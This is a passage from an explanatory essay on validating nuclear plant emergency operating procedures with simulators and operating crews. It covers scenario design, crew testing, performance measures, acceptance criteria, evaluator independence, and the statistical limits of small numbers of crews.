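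The latest edition, from the American Nuclear Society (2019), has five kinds of performance test. Steady-state tests check the readings while the plant is running evenly, and transient tests check how they change after a disturbance. Scenario-based tests check the simulator during the exercises that instructors actually use. Core tests check the behaviour of the nuclear fuel. In the fifth kind, engineers can replay a real plant event on the simulator and compare the two.

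The NRC accepts the standard as one way to meet its rules, but a plant may propose a different method if it can justify it. The NRC's current guide endorses the 2009 edition. The *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), released for public comment in April, would replace it and endorse the newer edition.

The standard is for training and examinations rather than testing procedures, but NUREG-0711 accepts a simulator that meets it as suitable for validation. It also requires the panels to look and work like the real ones, including panels the script doesn't use, because a neighbouring gauge can affect how operators use the one they need. Lighting and noise should match too. Readings must be accurate and arrive with the same delay as in the plant, since a gauge that responds too quickly would give the crew time they wouldn't really have.

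Judging a simulator's accuracy requires something to compare it with. US regulations define performance testing as comparing the simulator with the plant's "actual or predicted" performance, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), an early staff draft. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Simulator qualification plan* lists four sources for the comparison: data from the plant itself, data from similar plants, the output of engineering codes, and experts' best judgement.

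Engineers may have recordings of a turbine trip from their own plant to compare with the simulator. They almost certainly have none of B3, so they have to compare the simulator with another computer model or an expert's opinion. If they used the same code to write the technical guidelines and to check the simulator, a mistake in that code would appear in both, and a procedure could work on the simulator but fail in the plant.

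### Where the models are weakest

Severe accidents are the clearest gap. The working group behind the latest standard considered accidents like the one at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, as well as scenarios that go on for a long time, but decided both were out of scope. Plants may still use their simulators for them. The group also removed the fixed list of malfunctions that earlier simulators had to reproduce, because many didn't apply to new reactor designs, so each plant now has to work out its own list. A simulator can therefore meet the standard without anyone having checked how it behaves in a particular extreme accident.

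Work outside the control room is another weak point. When the crew telephones a colleague to operate a valve, the instructor plays the colleague and changes the valve's state from a console. In B2, the instructor simulates all the other ways of inserting the control rods and then reports that the rods haven't moved. Unless the instructor waits as long as the real work would take, the crew gets the result far too soon.

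NUREG-0711 calls for simulated accidents to include realistic delays, such as the time needed to put on protective clothing and pass through radiation controls. It suggests building a second simulator or a mock-up for important work at a complicated panel outside the control room.

In a real accident, heat, steam or a loss of power can make gauges wrong, but a simulator's gauges stay accurate unless somebody programs them to give false readings.

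Both scenarios in group C involve an unknown water level. In C2, the instructor fails all the level gauges five minutes after the shutdown signal. In C1, a steam leak heats the drywell above the boiling point of the water in the vessel. Water in the gauges' sensing lines may then boil, so the crew should stop trusting the readings. But the script includes no gauge fault and doesn't specify what the gauges should show. This makes a large difference to the test, because a steady, reassuring reading is much harder to distrust than a blank gauge.

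### Scripts that favour the procedure

A serious drawback of deriving scenarios from a procedure is that they miss any accident the procedure's writers overlooked, because the procedure has no path for it. This matters especially for symptom-based procedures. Their main advantage is supposed to be that they work in accidents nobody foresaw, and this method tests that claim least. Basing some scenarios on past events in the industry helps, but only with accidents that have already happened.

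The method also removes ambiguity, because the consultants chose symptoms to steer the crew down one path. Evaluators then compared the crew's actions with the script. Such a run shows that operators can take the right branch when the symptoms are clear. At Three Mile Island the symptoms were not clear, and the crew's instruments indicated that a relief valve had closed when it was still open. The summaries of the 25 scenarios don't mention any gauge with a false but believable reading.

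The scripts were also predictable. In at least 20 of the 25, the accident begins exactly three minutes into the run, so after a morning of runs an operator would expect it then. Real accidents come after months of uneventful operation, when operators' attention is on other things.

To limit these problems, the NRC says that nobody on the validation team should have worked on the design, though they may belong to the same organisation as the designers. It also says that the set should not include too many scenarios that are likely to end well, are easy to run, or are familiar "textbook" accidents that fit the procedures neatly.

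It is useful to have an outsider write the scenarios, but one who derived them all from the procedure's own branches would miss the same accidents as the procedure's writers. It would be better for the outsider to write some of the scripts without looking at the procedure, starting from the plant's equipment and the ways it can fail.

NUREG-0711 also recommends situations meant to cause errors, to see whether the crew can recover from them. Its example of a hard diagnosis is a leaking steam generator tube in a pressurized water reactor. Radioactive water leaks into the steam system, and the main sign is a rise in radiation there. If the radiation monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The crew can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but they may need their own understanding of the plant to work out what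 is wrong.

Filling a programme with surprise scenarios is open to reasonable objections. Each surprise works only once per crew, so the programme quickly runs short of operators who have not seen it. If a crew fails, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the procedure, the training or an unfair script. The experiments that show how much surprise affects performance come from aviation, so the exact size of the effect in a control room is unknown.

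The tests should still include surprises. A plant can use most of its runs to cover the branches and keep a few that the crew can't anticipate, with irregular starting times and at least one misleading gauge. Those runs need different scoring because there may be more good responses than the script can list. The testers can instead decide beforehand what state the plant must be in at the end, for example with the core still under water.

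## Running the test with operating crews

Once the scripts work on the simulator, a crew has to run them in an integrated system validation, the method that O'Hara and colleagues set out for the NRC. They considered it inadequate to validate something as complex as a nuclear plant by showing that its components were reliable, as engineers used to do, because the plant's performance depends on how the parts work together, sometimes in ways the designers didn't anticipate.

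They give four conditions for drawing conclusions about real operation from a test:

- **System representation.** The simulator, the crews and the events are close enough to the real ones.
- **Performance representation.** The measures cover everything important about performance, and the testers have sound standards for judging it.
- **Test design.** The way the testers run the trials doesn't distort the results.
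- **Statistical conclusion.** The data support the claim about how the system will perform in use.

A good simulator and a varied set of scenarios do much to meet the first condition. The second and third depend mostly on what happens on the test days.

### Choosing and training the crew

Operations Engineering, Inc. planned to use one normal shift of operators at Nine Mile Point, all working in their usual roles. People on the same shift already know how to work together, and using an ordinary shift avoids handpicking the plant's best operators. But testing with a single shift shows how the procedures work with only one group of people and one staffing level.

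The NRC later added that participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in experience, age and qualifications as the plant's own staff do. The plant should exclude members of the design organisation, anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation, and crews with a reputation for doing well. The tests should cover minimum, normal and maximum staffing levels and a shift handover.

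Minimum staffing matters because a procedure may require two things at once. In a full crew, one operator can watch the water level while another restores a pump, but in the smallest permitted crew the same person may have to do both.

Evaluators can find some staffing problems before anyone enters the simulator. The Krško plant in Slovenia revised twenty EOPs after installing equipment for accidents beyond its original design. Moyano de las Heras, Arroyo Zapata and Hervás Martín (2021), in *Experiences in Systematic Approach to Procedures Validation in Simulator*, describe how their company, Tecnatom, evaluated the new versions. For each scenario, the evaluators drew an operation sequence diagram, a timeline of what each control room operator has to do and when. They added the work outside the control room, using the plant's time estimates. One example covers the first 50 minutes of an accident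 in which the plant loses both power and coolant. From such a diagram, evaluators can see whether one person has two jobs at the same time, or whether the control room will have to wait for someone to reach a valve.

The crew also needs training before the test. At Nine Mile Point, the operators were to take a course on the history of symptom-based procedures, the structure of the new EOPs, how the plant had developed them, and the technical reasons for their instructions. The NRC wants participants to receive much the same training as the rest of the staff, without rehearsing the chosen scenarios. Training should continue until their performance stops improving, and the plant should check this before the validation begins, because otherwise the testers can't easily tell whether a crew had trouble with a step because it was badly written or because it was unfamiliar.

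A crew that is still learning a system may struggle in the first scenario and manage the last one easily, even if the two are equally difficult. This problem arose in a test of new digital turbine controls at an American plant, which Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2018) reported for Idaho National Laboratory in *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation*. The two supervisors and two reactor operators had been through the utility's training programme but had not yet received all the training for the new system. They became noticeably better at using it over the two days of testing.

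### Briefing the crew and starting the run

A test day goes more smoothly if the testers have already practised it. The Idaho team tried out the scenarios about a month beforehand, then held dry runs so the staff could practise their own tasks and check the recording equipment. The NRC also recommends a pilot study, with participants who won't take part in the real test.

At Nine Mile Point, the evaluator sets the simulator to the starting conditions in the script, then briefs the operators on the state of the plant and tells them to act as they would on a normal shift. The cover sheet for each scenario lists out-of-service equipment separately from the malfunctions. This is useful because a crew coming on shift would know that a generator was down for maintenance but not that the control rods were about to stick.

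The NRC recommends giving every crew standard instructions, because the wording of a briefing can change how people perform. For example, if a tester asks one crew to look out for confusing steps, that crew will probably read more carefully than usual.

The order of the scenarios can affect the results too. If every crew starts with the easiest accident and finishes with the hardest, the testers can't separate the difficulty of the last run from the effects of practice or fatigue. With only a few crews, assigning scenarios at random may leave one crew with most of the hard ones, so the NRC prefers a planned balance. O'Hara and colleagues include a Latin square for three crews and three scenarios. A constructed example looks like this:

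| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | Leak | Power failure | Stuck rods |
| Crew 2 | Power failure | Stuck rods | Leak |
| Crew 3 | Stuck rods | Leak | Power failure |

Each accident comes first for one crew, second for another and third for the remaining crew. But two of the three crews face the power failure straight after the leak. If they learn something useful from the leak, they have an advantage over the crew that starts with the power failure.

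During the run, the simulator runs in real time and the testers stay out of the way as far as possible. A tester who knows what is coming can give it away by glancing at a panel before the alarm sounds. Operators can also distort the results without being dishonest. They may want the new procedures to succeed, try to give the testers what they seem to want, guess how performance is supposed to vary, or try harder because people are watching.

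Testers need rules for interrupting a run, because simulators sometimes malfunction. The simulator had minor problems during the Idaho test, and an instructor explained them to the crew as they came up. Braarud and colleagues judged that this did not affect the validation. Reviewers would still want a log of what the instructor told the crew and when.

Some differences from real operation remain however well the testers behave. Shutting down a real reactor is expensive, but a simulated shutdown costs the company nothing, so crews in a simulator do not face the same conflict between safety and production. The NRC lists this among the limitations that a plant may need to record.

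### Comparing the crew with the script

The Nine Mile Point scripts have one column for the actions the operators should take and another for notes. If the crew performs an action correctly and at the right time, the evaluator ticks it. Otherwise the evaluator describes what happened and records a performance deviation, meaning a difference between what the crew did and what the script expected. Operations Engineering, Inc. listed seven kinds and divided them into errors of commission, in which an operator does something wrong, and errors of omission. The examples below are constructed for scenario B3, in which the reactor fails to shut down:

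| Deviation | Plan's category | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate step or action | Commission | An operator raises the water level when it should stay low |
| Incorrect decision | Commission | The crew decides against injecting boron, although the torus has reached 110°F |
| Misinterpreted step | Commission | An operator reads "lower the level" as an instruction about pressure |
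| Expected action not performed | Omission | Nobody stops the recirculation pumps |
| Procedural limit violated | Omission | Pressure in the vessel rises above 1,080 psi |
| Procedure step omitted | Omission | The reader misses the line about the mode switch |
| Caution not observed | Omission | The crew restarts injection quickly, despite a warning that cold water could raise the power |

These categories overlap. An operator who omits a step has usually also failed to take an expected action, so the evaluator's description of what happened is more useful than the number of deviations in each category. A deviation can also be a sensible response that the script's author didn't think of.

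The plant can also end up in trouble when a crew follows every step. After each run, the evaluator therefore records on a checklist whether the prescribed actions stabilised the plant, an item the IAEA's sample form lacks. The only options are yes or no, with space for comments, so the evaluator still has to decide what counts as stable.

After each run, the operators also fill in a questionnaire with nine yes-or-no questions, including whether any step was hard to understand and whether the procedures ever misled them. The evaluator then goes through the answers with them. This can explain things an observer can't see, such as why an operator hesitated for half a minute before turning a switch. However, some operators may be reluctant to admit confusion because their names are on the forms and they will have to discuss their answers with the evaluator.

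The Idaho team explained to the operators how it would protect their confidentiality and asked them to sign a consent form. It planned to delete the video recordings once the plant had accepted the report. The operators answered a questionnaire after each scenario, took part in a group interview, and had a final debriefing in which they could raise anything else.

### Measuring performance

Testers need several measures to judge how close the plant came to a limit and whether the crew understood what was happening. A list of deviations shows neither, and any measure can mislead when used alone.

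| Measure | How testers take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plant parameters | The simulator records pressure, temperature and water level for comparison with their limits | An automatic system may have rescued the plant from a poor response |
| Task time | Observers or the simulator time the crew from the first cue to the finished action | A fast response may be the wrong one |
| Omitted and wrong actions | Observers compare the crew's actions with a script or task analysis | The script may leave out an acceptable response |
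| Situation awareness | Testers question the crew during a pause, collect self-ratings, or watch for signs of understanding | Questions can prompt the crew, and operators can be confidently wrong |
| Workload | Operators rate the demands on them after the run | There is no obvious point at which a rating becomes unacceptable |

In a digital control room, testers may also time secondary tasks, such as finding the right screen, which take attention away from controlling the plant.

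The Idaho observers used SCORE (Supervisory Control Rating and Evaluation). For each event in a scenario, experts write down the crew's overall goals, then more detailed goals, and sometimes visible actions that would count as evidence. In an example with a turbine trip and an open steam line, two of the detailed goals are to detect the trip within 15 seconds and to notice that two isolation valves are open. An observer rates each goal from 1 (strongly not acceptable) to 6 (strongly acceptable). The scale has no neutral midpoint, so an observer who is unsure has to lean one way with a 3 or a 4.

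Rating how well a crew meets each goal gives the crew more freedom than ticking off actions, but the rating depends more on the observer's judgement. Braarud and colleagues recommend writing down beforehand what counts as acceptable performance for each goal.

### Finding out what the crew understands

Situation awareness is how well an operator's picture of the plant matches its actual state. It includes noticing the important readings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. The crew at Three Mile Island noticed the high water level in the pressurizer but misunderstood what it meant.

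The most direct way to measure how well operators understand the plant's state is to freeze the simulator without warning, hide the displays and ask them questions. A tester might ask whether pressure has risen in the last few minutes, where the water is going and which limit the plant will reach first. The testers can check many of the answers against the simulator's records, so the score doesn't depend on how confident the operators feel.

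Freezing the simulator to question the crew also disturbs the run. The pause gives the crew time to think, and a question about the torus temperature may remind someone to check it. Cautious plant staff would therefore time critical actions in separate runs, without freezes.

Braarud and colleagues considered measures of this kind but judged them too much work for a limited upgrade. Instead, they used observers' judgements and a short version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate their own awareness after the run. They treated the SART ratings as supplementary because the technique has limited validity and does little to help diagnose problems. A crew that has confidently misdiagnosed an accident could give itself a high score. They also found that few, if any, measures of situation awareness had been substantially validated for evaluating control rooms.

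Researchers have more recently tried to predict situation awareness from the conditions in which operators work. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, built a model from 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. They identified 11 factors that affect awareness and found that training quality and stress mattered most. They then trained a neural network to predict SART scores from these factors and tested it with simulated steam generator tube ruptures. The average error was 13.8 per cent, or a little under 3 points on a score of 20.

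Chen and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the predicted and reported scores. This is weak evidence that the two agree, because an experiment with sparse or noisy data can miss a real difference. The larger problem for procedure testing is that the network predicts SART scores, which are operators' own ratings of their awareness. The model might eventually help a plant identify conditions in which crews are likely to lose track of events, but it doesn't show whether a particular procedure prevents this.

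The Idaho team measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire in which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is quick and doesn't interrupt the run, but someone still has to decide how much workload is too much. One option is to compare the scores with those from the old control room. Braarud and colleagues point out that this works badly when the task has changed, for example when a computer now tests valves that operators used to test by hand.

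### Deciding what counts as a pass

The NRC divides measures into pass-or-fail measures, which determine whether the plant can accept the system, and diagnostic measures, which help explain what happened. For an EOP, a pass-or-fail measure might be whether the core stayed under water, and a diagnostic measure might be workload. If the crew kept the core covered but reported extreme workload, the run would pass, but the testers would have good reason to look for steps that demanded too much at once.

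Before the test, the plant has to specify whether each measure is pass/fail or diagnostic and set an acceptable result for it. Otherwise a tester could decide after a bad run that the failed measure was only diagnostic. The acceptable result can come from an engineering requirement, earlier systems, or expert judgement. Engineering requirements are often the best choice for EOPs because accident analysis can supply limits and deadlines.

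The Nine Mile Point plan contains no such division and sets no number of deviations at which the procedures fail. It was meant to find faults before the plant issued the first official version, and it is well suited to that. Without a pass mark, though, the plant would still have to decide whether the corrected procedures were good enough.

At Krško, by contrast, the evaluators set four acceptance criteria before two shifts of licensed operators ran the scenarios:

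1. The main plant readings were stable within their operating ranges or moving as expected.
2. The procedures brought the crew to the planned end state in a reasonable sequence and time, with no major problems from the changes.
3. The crew used the new equipment correctly, and it made operation safer, easier and simpler than before.
4. The crew completed every time-critical and time-sensitive action within its prescribed time.

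Moyano de las Heras and colleagues report that both the procedures and the crews met the criteria in every scenario. The fourth criterion is the most objective, but the paper doesn't give the measured times, so readers can't tell how much time the crews had to spare. The third criterion requires a comparison with the previous arrangement, but the paper doesn't describe any runs with the old procedures.

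The second criterion has a different weakness. The evaluators compared each run with the operation sequence diagrams, but when a crew took another route or needed more time, the evaluators revised the diagram to match. These revisions make the diagrams more accurate for future planning, but unless the evaluators kept the original version for scoring, a slow crew could change the standard used to judge it.

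The Idaho team counted a result as a potential discrepancy if a high-priority SCORE goal scored 2 or lower, the average across those goals was 3 or lower, or a workload or awareness rating fell in the worst quarter of its scale. Observers then discussed the potential discrepancies and sorted the confirmed ones into three priority levels. The plant had to fix priority 1 problems, which had direct, indirect or potential consequences for safety or plant availability. It had to consider fixing priority 2 problems and could leave priority 3 problems for later changes.

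After 11 planned scenarios, the team reported no priority 1 problems and about 30 priority 2 problems, some of them listed twice. It concluded that the plant could accept the new controls if it dealt with the priority 2 problems satisfactorily. The crew achieved its main goals and found the new system much better for some tasks, including automatic valve testing.

The numerical thresholds seem to have mattered less than the observers' judgement. The simulator couldn't yet produce some of the malfunctions, so the team relied mainly on interviews and observations to identify and rank the problems. At least one ranking is open to question. The button for stopping the turbine by closing all its valves was greyed out and didn't work. The report describes the button as particularly important and says it should always be available, yet lists the fault as priority 2 without explaining why it couldn't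 affect safety or availability.

### Tracing a problem to its cause

At Nine Mile Point, every deviation or complaint gets a number and a discrepancy resolution report. The report identifies the scenario, procedure and step, and describes the problem. Reviewers decide whether to correct the problem and must justify leaving it uncorrected. Operators can also report problems during later training courses, and these go through the same process. This gives the plant a chance to catch faults that its one test crew missed.

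The difficult part is working out what caused the problem. Suppose a crew opens a valve four minutes late. The testers know that something went wrong, but they need the interviews, recordings and timings to find out why. In this constructed example, the same delay has several possible explanations:

| What the testers learn | Likely cause | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| The operator read the step twice and two colleagues disagreed about its meaning | Procedure | Rewrite the step |
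| The operator understood the step but had never learned how to work the valve | Training | Add practice on the valve |
| The operator knew what to do but couldn't find the right switch | Hardware | Move or relabel the switch |
| The only available operator was busy with another urgent step | Staffing | Add a person or change the order of the steps |
| The simulator failed to sound an alarm that would sound in the plant | The test itself | Repair the simulator and repeat the run |

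In practice, the causes are hard to separate. The Idaho operators skipped the first step of a procedure because they didn't know where to find a status light. The team classified this as a procedure problem and suggested adding the light's location to the text, although better training or a more obvious display might also have helped. Operators were also confused when alarms cleared automatically after a turbine trip, which the team classified as both a procedure problem and a training problem.

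Training is often the easiest correction to make. Operations Engineering, Inc. included training changes as a way to clarify steps that operators had misunderstood. This may help the current staff, but the plant then has to teach the same point to every new operator, who may not remember it in an emergency. If a trained crew misreads a sentence, rewriting it is usually a better first step.

Testing two new things together makes it even harder to find the cause of a crew's mistake. The Nine Mile Point runs were also meant to evaluate a new computer display that summarised the most important plant readings. Of the 18 numbered questions about the operators' overall impressions, 15 were about this display and only three about the EOPs. The evaluator recorded whether the display was on, but if a crew missed the moment to enter a procedure, the cause could still have been either the entry conditions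 or the way the display presented them.

The NRC also wants plants to consider discrepancies together. One badly labelled switch may be a minor problem, but several on the same panel could seriously slow a crew down. They may also suggest that nobody checked the labels properly, in which case the plant should look at the other panels too.

### When to run the test again

Before a plant accepts the system, it has to resolve any discrepancy that caused a failure on a pass-or-fail measure. The NRC generally expects the plant to check the correction with the same method that found the problem. Comparing the procedure with a list again is enough if that is how a reviewer found a wrong valve number. But if a crew ran out of time on the simulator, the correction calls for another simulator run, because a desk review of the new wording won't show whether crews can finish in time.

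The check also has to show that the correction hasn't created a new problem. Moving a step earlier may solve one delay but cause another, because the operator performing it can no longer watch the water level. When a plant makes many changes, each may look harmless on its own, so the NRC suggests that the plant may need to validate the final version as a whole.

When a system already in use is changed, the NRC considers how the change affects the crew's work. A new validation may be unnecessary if the change is minor and unlikely to affect workload or errors. A change that gives operators different tasks, makes their work more complex or alters the pace of events needs closer attention. By that standard, correcting a page number wouldn't require a new validation, but asking an operator to carry out two procedures at once probably would.

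Nine Mile Point's plan had four steps for resolving discrepancies, none of which repeated the scenario. The plant could therefore complete every resolution report without seeing a crew use the corrected text. A repeat run wouldn't be simple to arrange, because the original crew would know what was coming and might succeed from memory. A fresh crew would give a fairer test, but repeat runs, like surprise scenarios, soon leave a plant with no fresh crews.

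### Who should evaluate the crew

Evaluators need to know the plant well enough to tell a dangerous mistake from an unusual but sensible decision. The people who know the new procedures best are often the ones who wrote them, and they may judge the procedures too leniently. A writer who knows what a step is supposed to mean may blame the operator for misreading it. This is a good reason for the NRC's rule against having designers on the validation team.

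Braarud and colleagues found full independence hard to achieve, so the Idaho project used two teams. The lead team had two members from the Institute for Energy Technology who had not worked on the earlier design and testing. They drafted the scenarios and measures from project documents, and their institute made the final decisions about the test. A support team from the utility, the laboratory and a consultancy supplied detailed knowledge of the plant and the new controls.

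This was a reasonable compromise, but the support team still had influence. Five expert observers helped judge the discrepancies, and since the lead team had only two members, at least three of the five must have come from the support team. It would have been useful to see the judgements each observer made before the group discussion, particularly on the disabled turbine button.

Tecnatom was also only partly independent at Krško. The plant wrote the revised procedures and chose the scenarios, and Tecnatom reviewed the text before running the simulator tests. The plant included most of Tecnatom's suggestions in a new version, so the evaluators were testing a text they had helped to improve. Moyano de las Heras and colleagues then reported the positive result themselves. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a separate evaluator would have had less reason to expect the changes to work.

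The NRC also asks that someone other than the original analyst check the data analysis, although both may work for the same organisation. That person can recalculate the times from the simulator's records and compare the observers' notes with the video. This check is much more useful if the plant keeps the original records, including those of runs that went badly.

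## How much a few crews can prove

The tests in the previous section each involved at most two crews, and such small numbers are normal. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) describes validations at two South Korean plants then under construction. The schedule called for three crews, each spending a week on seven scenarios lasting one to two hours.

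Tests use few crews mainly because crews are hard to get. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, point out that other work always competes for operators' time, and they don't expect this to improve. A test also needs simulator engineers and plant experts, who have their own jobs, and it often comes at the end of a project, when everyone wants to finish. Even with unlimited money, a plant has only so many crews, and the one in the IAEA's cost estimate had six in total.

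### What a clean record rules out

Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of failing, independent of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a procedure that fails half the time, three runs would still all succeed one time in eight, so three successes do not rule out a terrible procedure.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which the record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

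(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

| Independent runs, all successful | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With no failures and a large *n*, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. It rises quickly if any run fails. With one failure in eight runs it is 47 per cent, and a plant would need 93 runs to show a failure rate below 5 per cent despite one failure.

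The 63 per cent figure is an upper bound on the share of crews that would fail, and nobody who watched three crews succeed would guess that the rate was that high. But anyone who believes the rate is low must be basing that belief mostly on something other than the three runs.

A plant with six crews could test all six, which would leave no untested crews, but it would still have to guess how the same crews would perform on other days. According to O'Hara and colleagues, performance on a complex task varies between crews and also within the same crew from one scenario to the next, even under similar conditions. Operators also leave, and the crew on duty in ten years may include none of the people who were tested.

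### Why seven scenarios don't make seven trials

The Korean schedule has 21 runs. If all 21 had succeeded and each counted as an independent trial, the bound would be 13 per cent instead of 63. But runs by the same crew tend to succeed or fail together, because the same people bring the same training, habits and misunderstandings to every scenario.

In an extreme case, 30 per cent of crews might have misunderstood how the procedures fit together and would fail every scenario, while the rest would pass every one. Three crews chosen at random would all be good ones 34 per cent of the time, and the plant would then see 21 successes in 21 runs. If the runs were independent, a 30 per cent failure rate would produce that record only about once in 1,800 attempts. Adding more scenarios wouldn't help, because each crew would keep passing or keep failing.

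Real crews fall somewhere between these cases. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this problem. If each of several crews performs *m* runs, and ρ measures how alike one crew's runs are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

*effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

For three crews with seven successful runs each, the correction gives:

| Similarity of a crew's runs (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Upper 95% bound |
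|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | about 27% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | about 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Three crews are too few to measure ρ with any precision, so plant staff can't tell from them which row applies to their plant. Repeated runs of a single AI agent raise the same problem.

Even the top row describes an average over the seven scenarios. To judge how crews cope with one particular accident, the plant has at most three trials. The crews aren't fully independent either, since one instructor may have taught them all the same mistake.

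Boring and Lau add that this kind of generalization strictly requires a random choice of both crews and scenarios, which plants rarely manage.

### Getting more from each run

A count of passes leaves out how close each crew came to the time limit. If the limit is 30 minutes, three crews that finish in 6, 7 and 8 minutes have the same record as three that finish in 27, 28 and 29, but the faster times are better evidence that other crews would also meet the limit.

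O'Hara and colleagues recommend looking at the whole range of performance that the results predict, because single runs can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. One way to calculate the range is a tolerance limit, a time that a stated share of crews should beat. If completion times are normally distributed, three crews are enough to set a time that 95 per cent of all crews should beat, with 95 per cent confidence. That time is 7.66 standard deviations above the three crews' average. In this constructed example the standard deviation is 1 minute, so the tolerance limit for the fast crews is 14.7 minutes, well inside the 30 allowed. For the slow crews it is 35.7 minutes, so the plant should treat their three passes as a warning.

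Three crews can therefore support a strong claim about time if the bell curve is right. That is a big assumption, because a crew may misdiagnose the accident and spend 40 minutes on the wrong problem, and three ordinary times don't show how common such crews are. The calculation is useful for routine actions with clear cues, where crews differ mainly in speed, but it is unreliable for difficult diagnoses.

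### The practitioners' reply

Many people who carry out validations would object to this arithmetic because their aim is to find defects, not to estimate a failure rate. Their confidence in the result comes from several kinds of evidence that agree.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's report covers a February 2015 workshop in Charlotte, North Carolina, where 28 invited specialists discussed how a validation could give "reasonable confidence" in a control room. Robert Fuld of Westinghouse argued there that a test can prove a design inadequate but can never prove it adequate. He considered a pass weak evidence because the design may still fail later. He thought repeating successful runs added little, and that confidence should come from careful development, a demanding set of scenarios and independently set safety limits.

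Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, compared the final decision to a trial. The validation team has plant readings, observers' ratings, operators' comments and other evidence, some of it contradictory, and no formula can turn this into a decision. He wanted the team to check the individual measures against their criteria and then, as a separate step, argue from all the evidence to a conclusion.

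Much of this is right. Hypothesis tests were designed for cleaner experiments with narrower questions. Boring and Lau report that full-scope simulator studies typically need more than ten data points per condition to detect a medium-sized difference, and usually more to show that two designs are equivalent. An engineer who understands why a pump will restore the water level also has knowledge that counting crews cannot provide.

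O'Hara and colleagues, by contrast, want the validation team to assume that performance is unacceptable until the evidence shows otherwise. If the team instead assumes the design is fine until proven otherwise, a small, noisy test makes the design more likely to pass, because such a test seldom proves anything. Yet they describe a successful programme as one that has "failed to invalidate the design", which is close to Fuld's position. A badly run test could fail to invalidate almost any design, so this result means little unless the test had a good chance of finding a fault.

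### How well a few crews find defects

The same formula as before gives that chance. If a defect would cause trouble for a share *q* of crews, the probability that at least one of *n* crews has trouble with it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of crews the defect would affect | Found with 1 crew | Found with 3 crews | Found with 8 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 83% |
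| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |

The practitioners are right about common defects. Three crews will probably stumble over a step that confuses half of all operators, and plant staff can fix it without knowing whether the share is 40 or 60 per cent. But three crews would miss a defect about half the time if it affects one crew in five, and about six times in seven if it affects one in twenty. These figures assume that a scenario reaches the faulty step and that somebody notices when a crew has trouble with it.

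Aiming to find defects rather than estimate a rate therefore helps less than it first appears. If a plant finds no defects, it again has a clean record, and the same bound applies.

### Whether the evidence really converges

The argument from converging evidence is better, but it works only if the different kinds of evidence can be wrong independently. Measures from a single run often can't, because they all depend on the same crew. If that crew is unusually capable, the water level will stay high, the observers will give good ratings and the operators will report a light workload.

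If a plant has three clean runs and wants to claim a failure rate below 5 per cent, its earlier tests, engineering analysis and experience must provide as much evidence as roughly 56 more clean runs. They might do so if, for example, the plant has used nearly the same procedure for twenty years or the time margin is enormous. The claim then rests mainly on that experience or margin, so the validation report should argue for it at length instead of devoting most of its pages to the three runs.

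Hard scenarios deserve some extra weight. A crew that handles a large leak with two pumps out of service could probably handle the same leak with both pumps running. But the crew might not be able to handle a slow leak with a misleading gauge, which is hard in a different way. The workshop participants listed it as an open research question whether success in extreme events predicts success in the accidents a plant was designed for.

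They also disagreed about how to treat a failure. One comment in the Nuclear Energy Agency's record is that a single failure with no pattern behind it is an aberration and doesn't fail the design. Another is that any crew missing a main objective counts as a validation failure. The lenient rule seems very hard to defend with three crews, because one failure is a third of the sample and a pattern takes at least two. Testers should count a failure unless they can trace it to a broken simulator or some other fault in the test, in which case they should report the fault and repeat the run.

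### Testing in stages and building a case

The workshop's most popular proposal was to rely less on one big test at the end. Many participants wanted validation to begin early in the design and continue in stages, and some suggested continuing it after the plant starts operating. The report cites a three-stage scheme that begins with a table-top exercise, continues with a table-top walkthrough using the procedures, and ends with a full operational trial.

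Boring's *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* gives a schedule for testing new control room software. When the design is 30 per cent complete, operators and experts comment on still pictures of the screens. At 70 per cent, operators use a working prototype. At 100 per cent, there may be a rehearsal before the formal validation. Problems are much easier to fix at 30 per cent than at 100 per cent. A plant could easily adapt the idea to EOPs by trying draft procedures on a few operators before the writers have finished.

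This is a good way to improve a procedure, but counting the early results as proof is harder to justify because each stage tests a different version. If the writers reorder ten steps after the prototype trial, the trial is still decent evidence about the steps they left alone, but little evidence about how the new sequence works. The Nuclear Energy Agency's report doesn't settle how to combine results from different stages. The NRC would also exclude operators who took part in early trials from the final test, so a plant with six crews could have few eligible people left.

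Several participants favoured bringing the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. For a validation, this means weighing the worst performance as well as the typical one, explaining conflicting results, and judging how far the simulator and scenarios can be trusted. A safety case makes gaps easier to see, but it can also become advocacy, since the people who write it usually want the plant to pass. As with pass marks, it helps if the plant decides before the test which results would make it abandon the claim.

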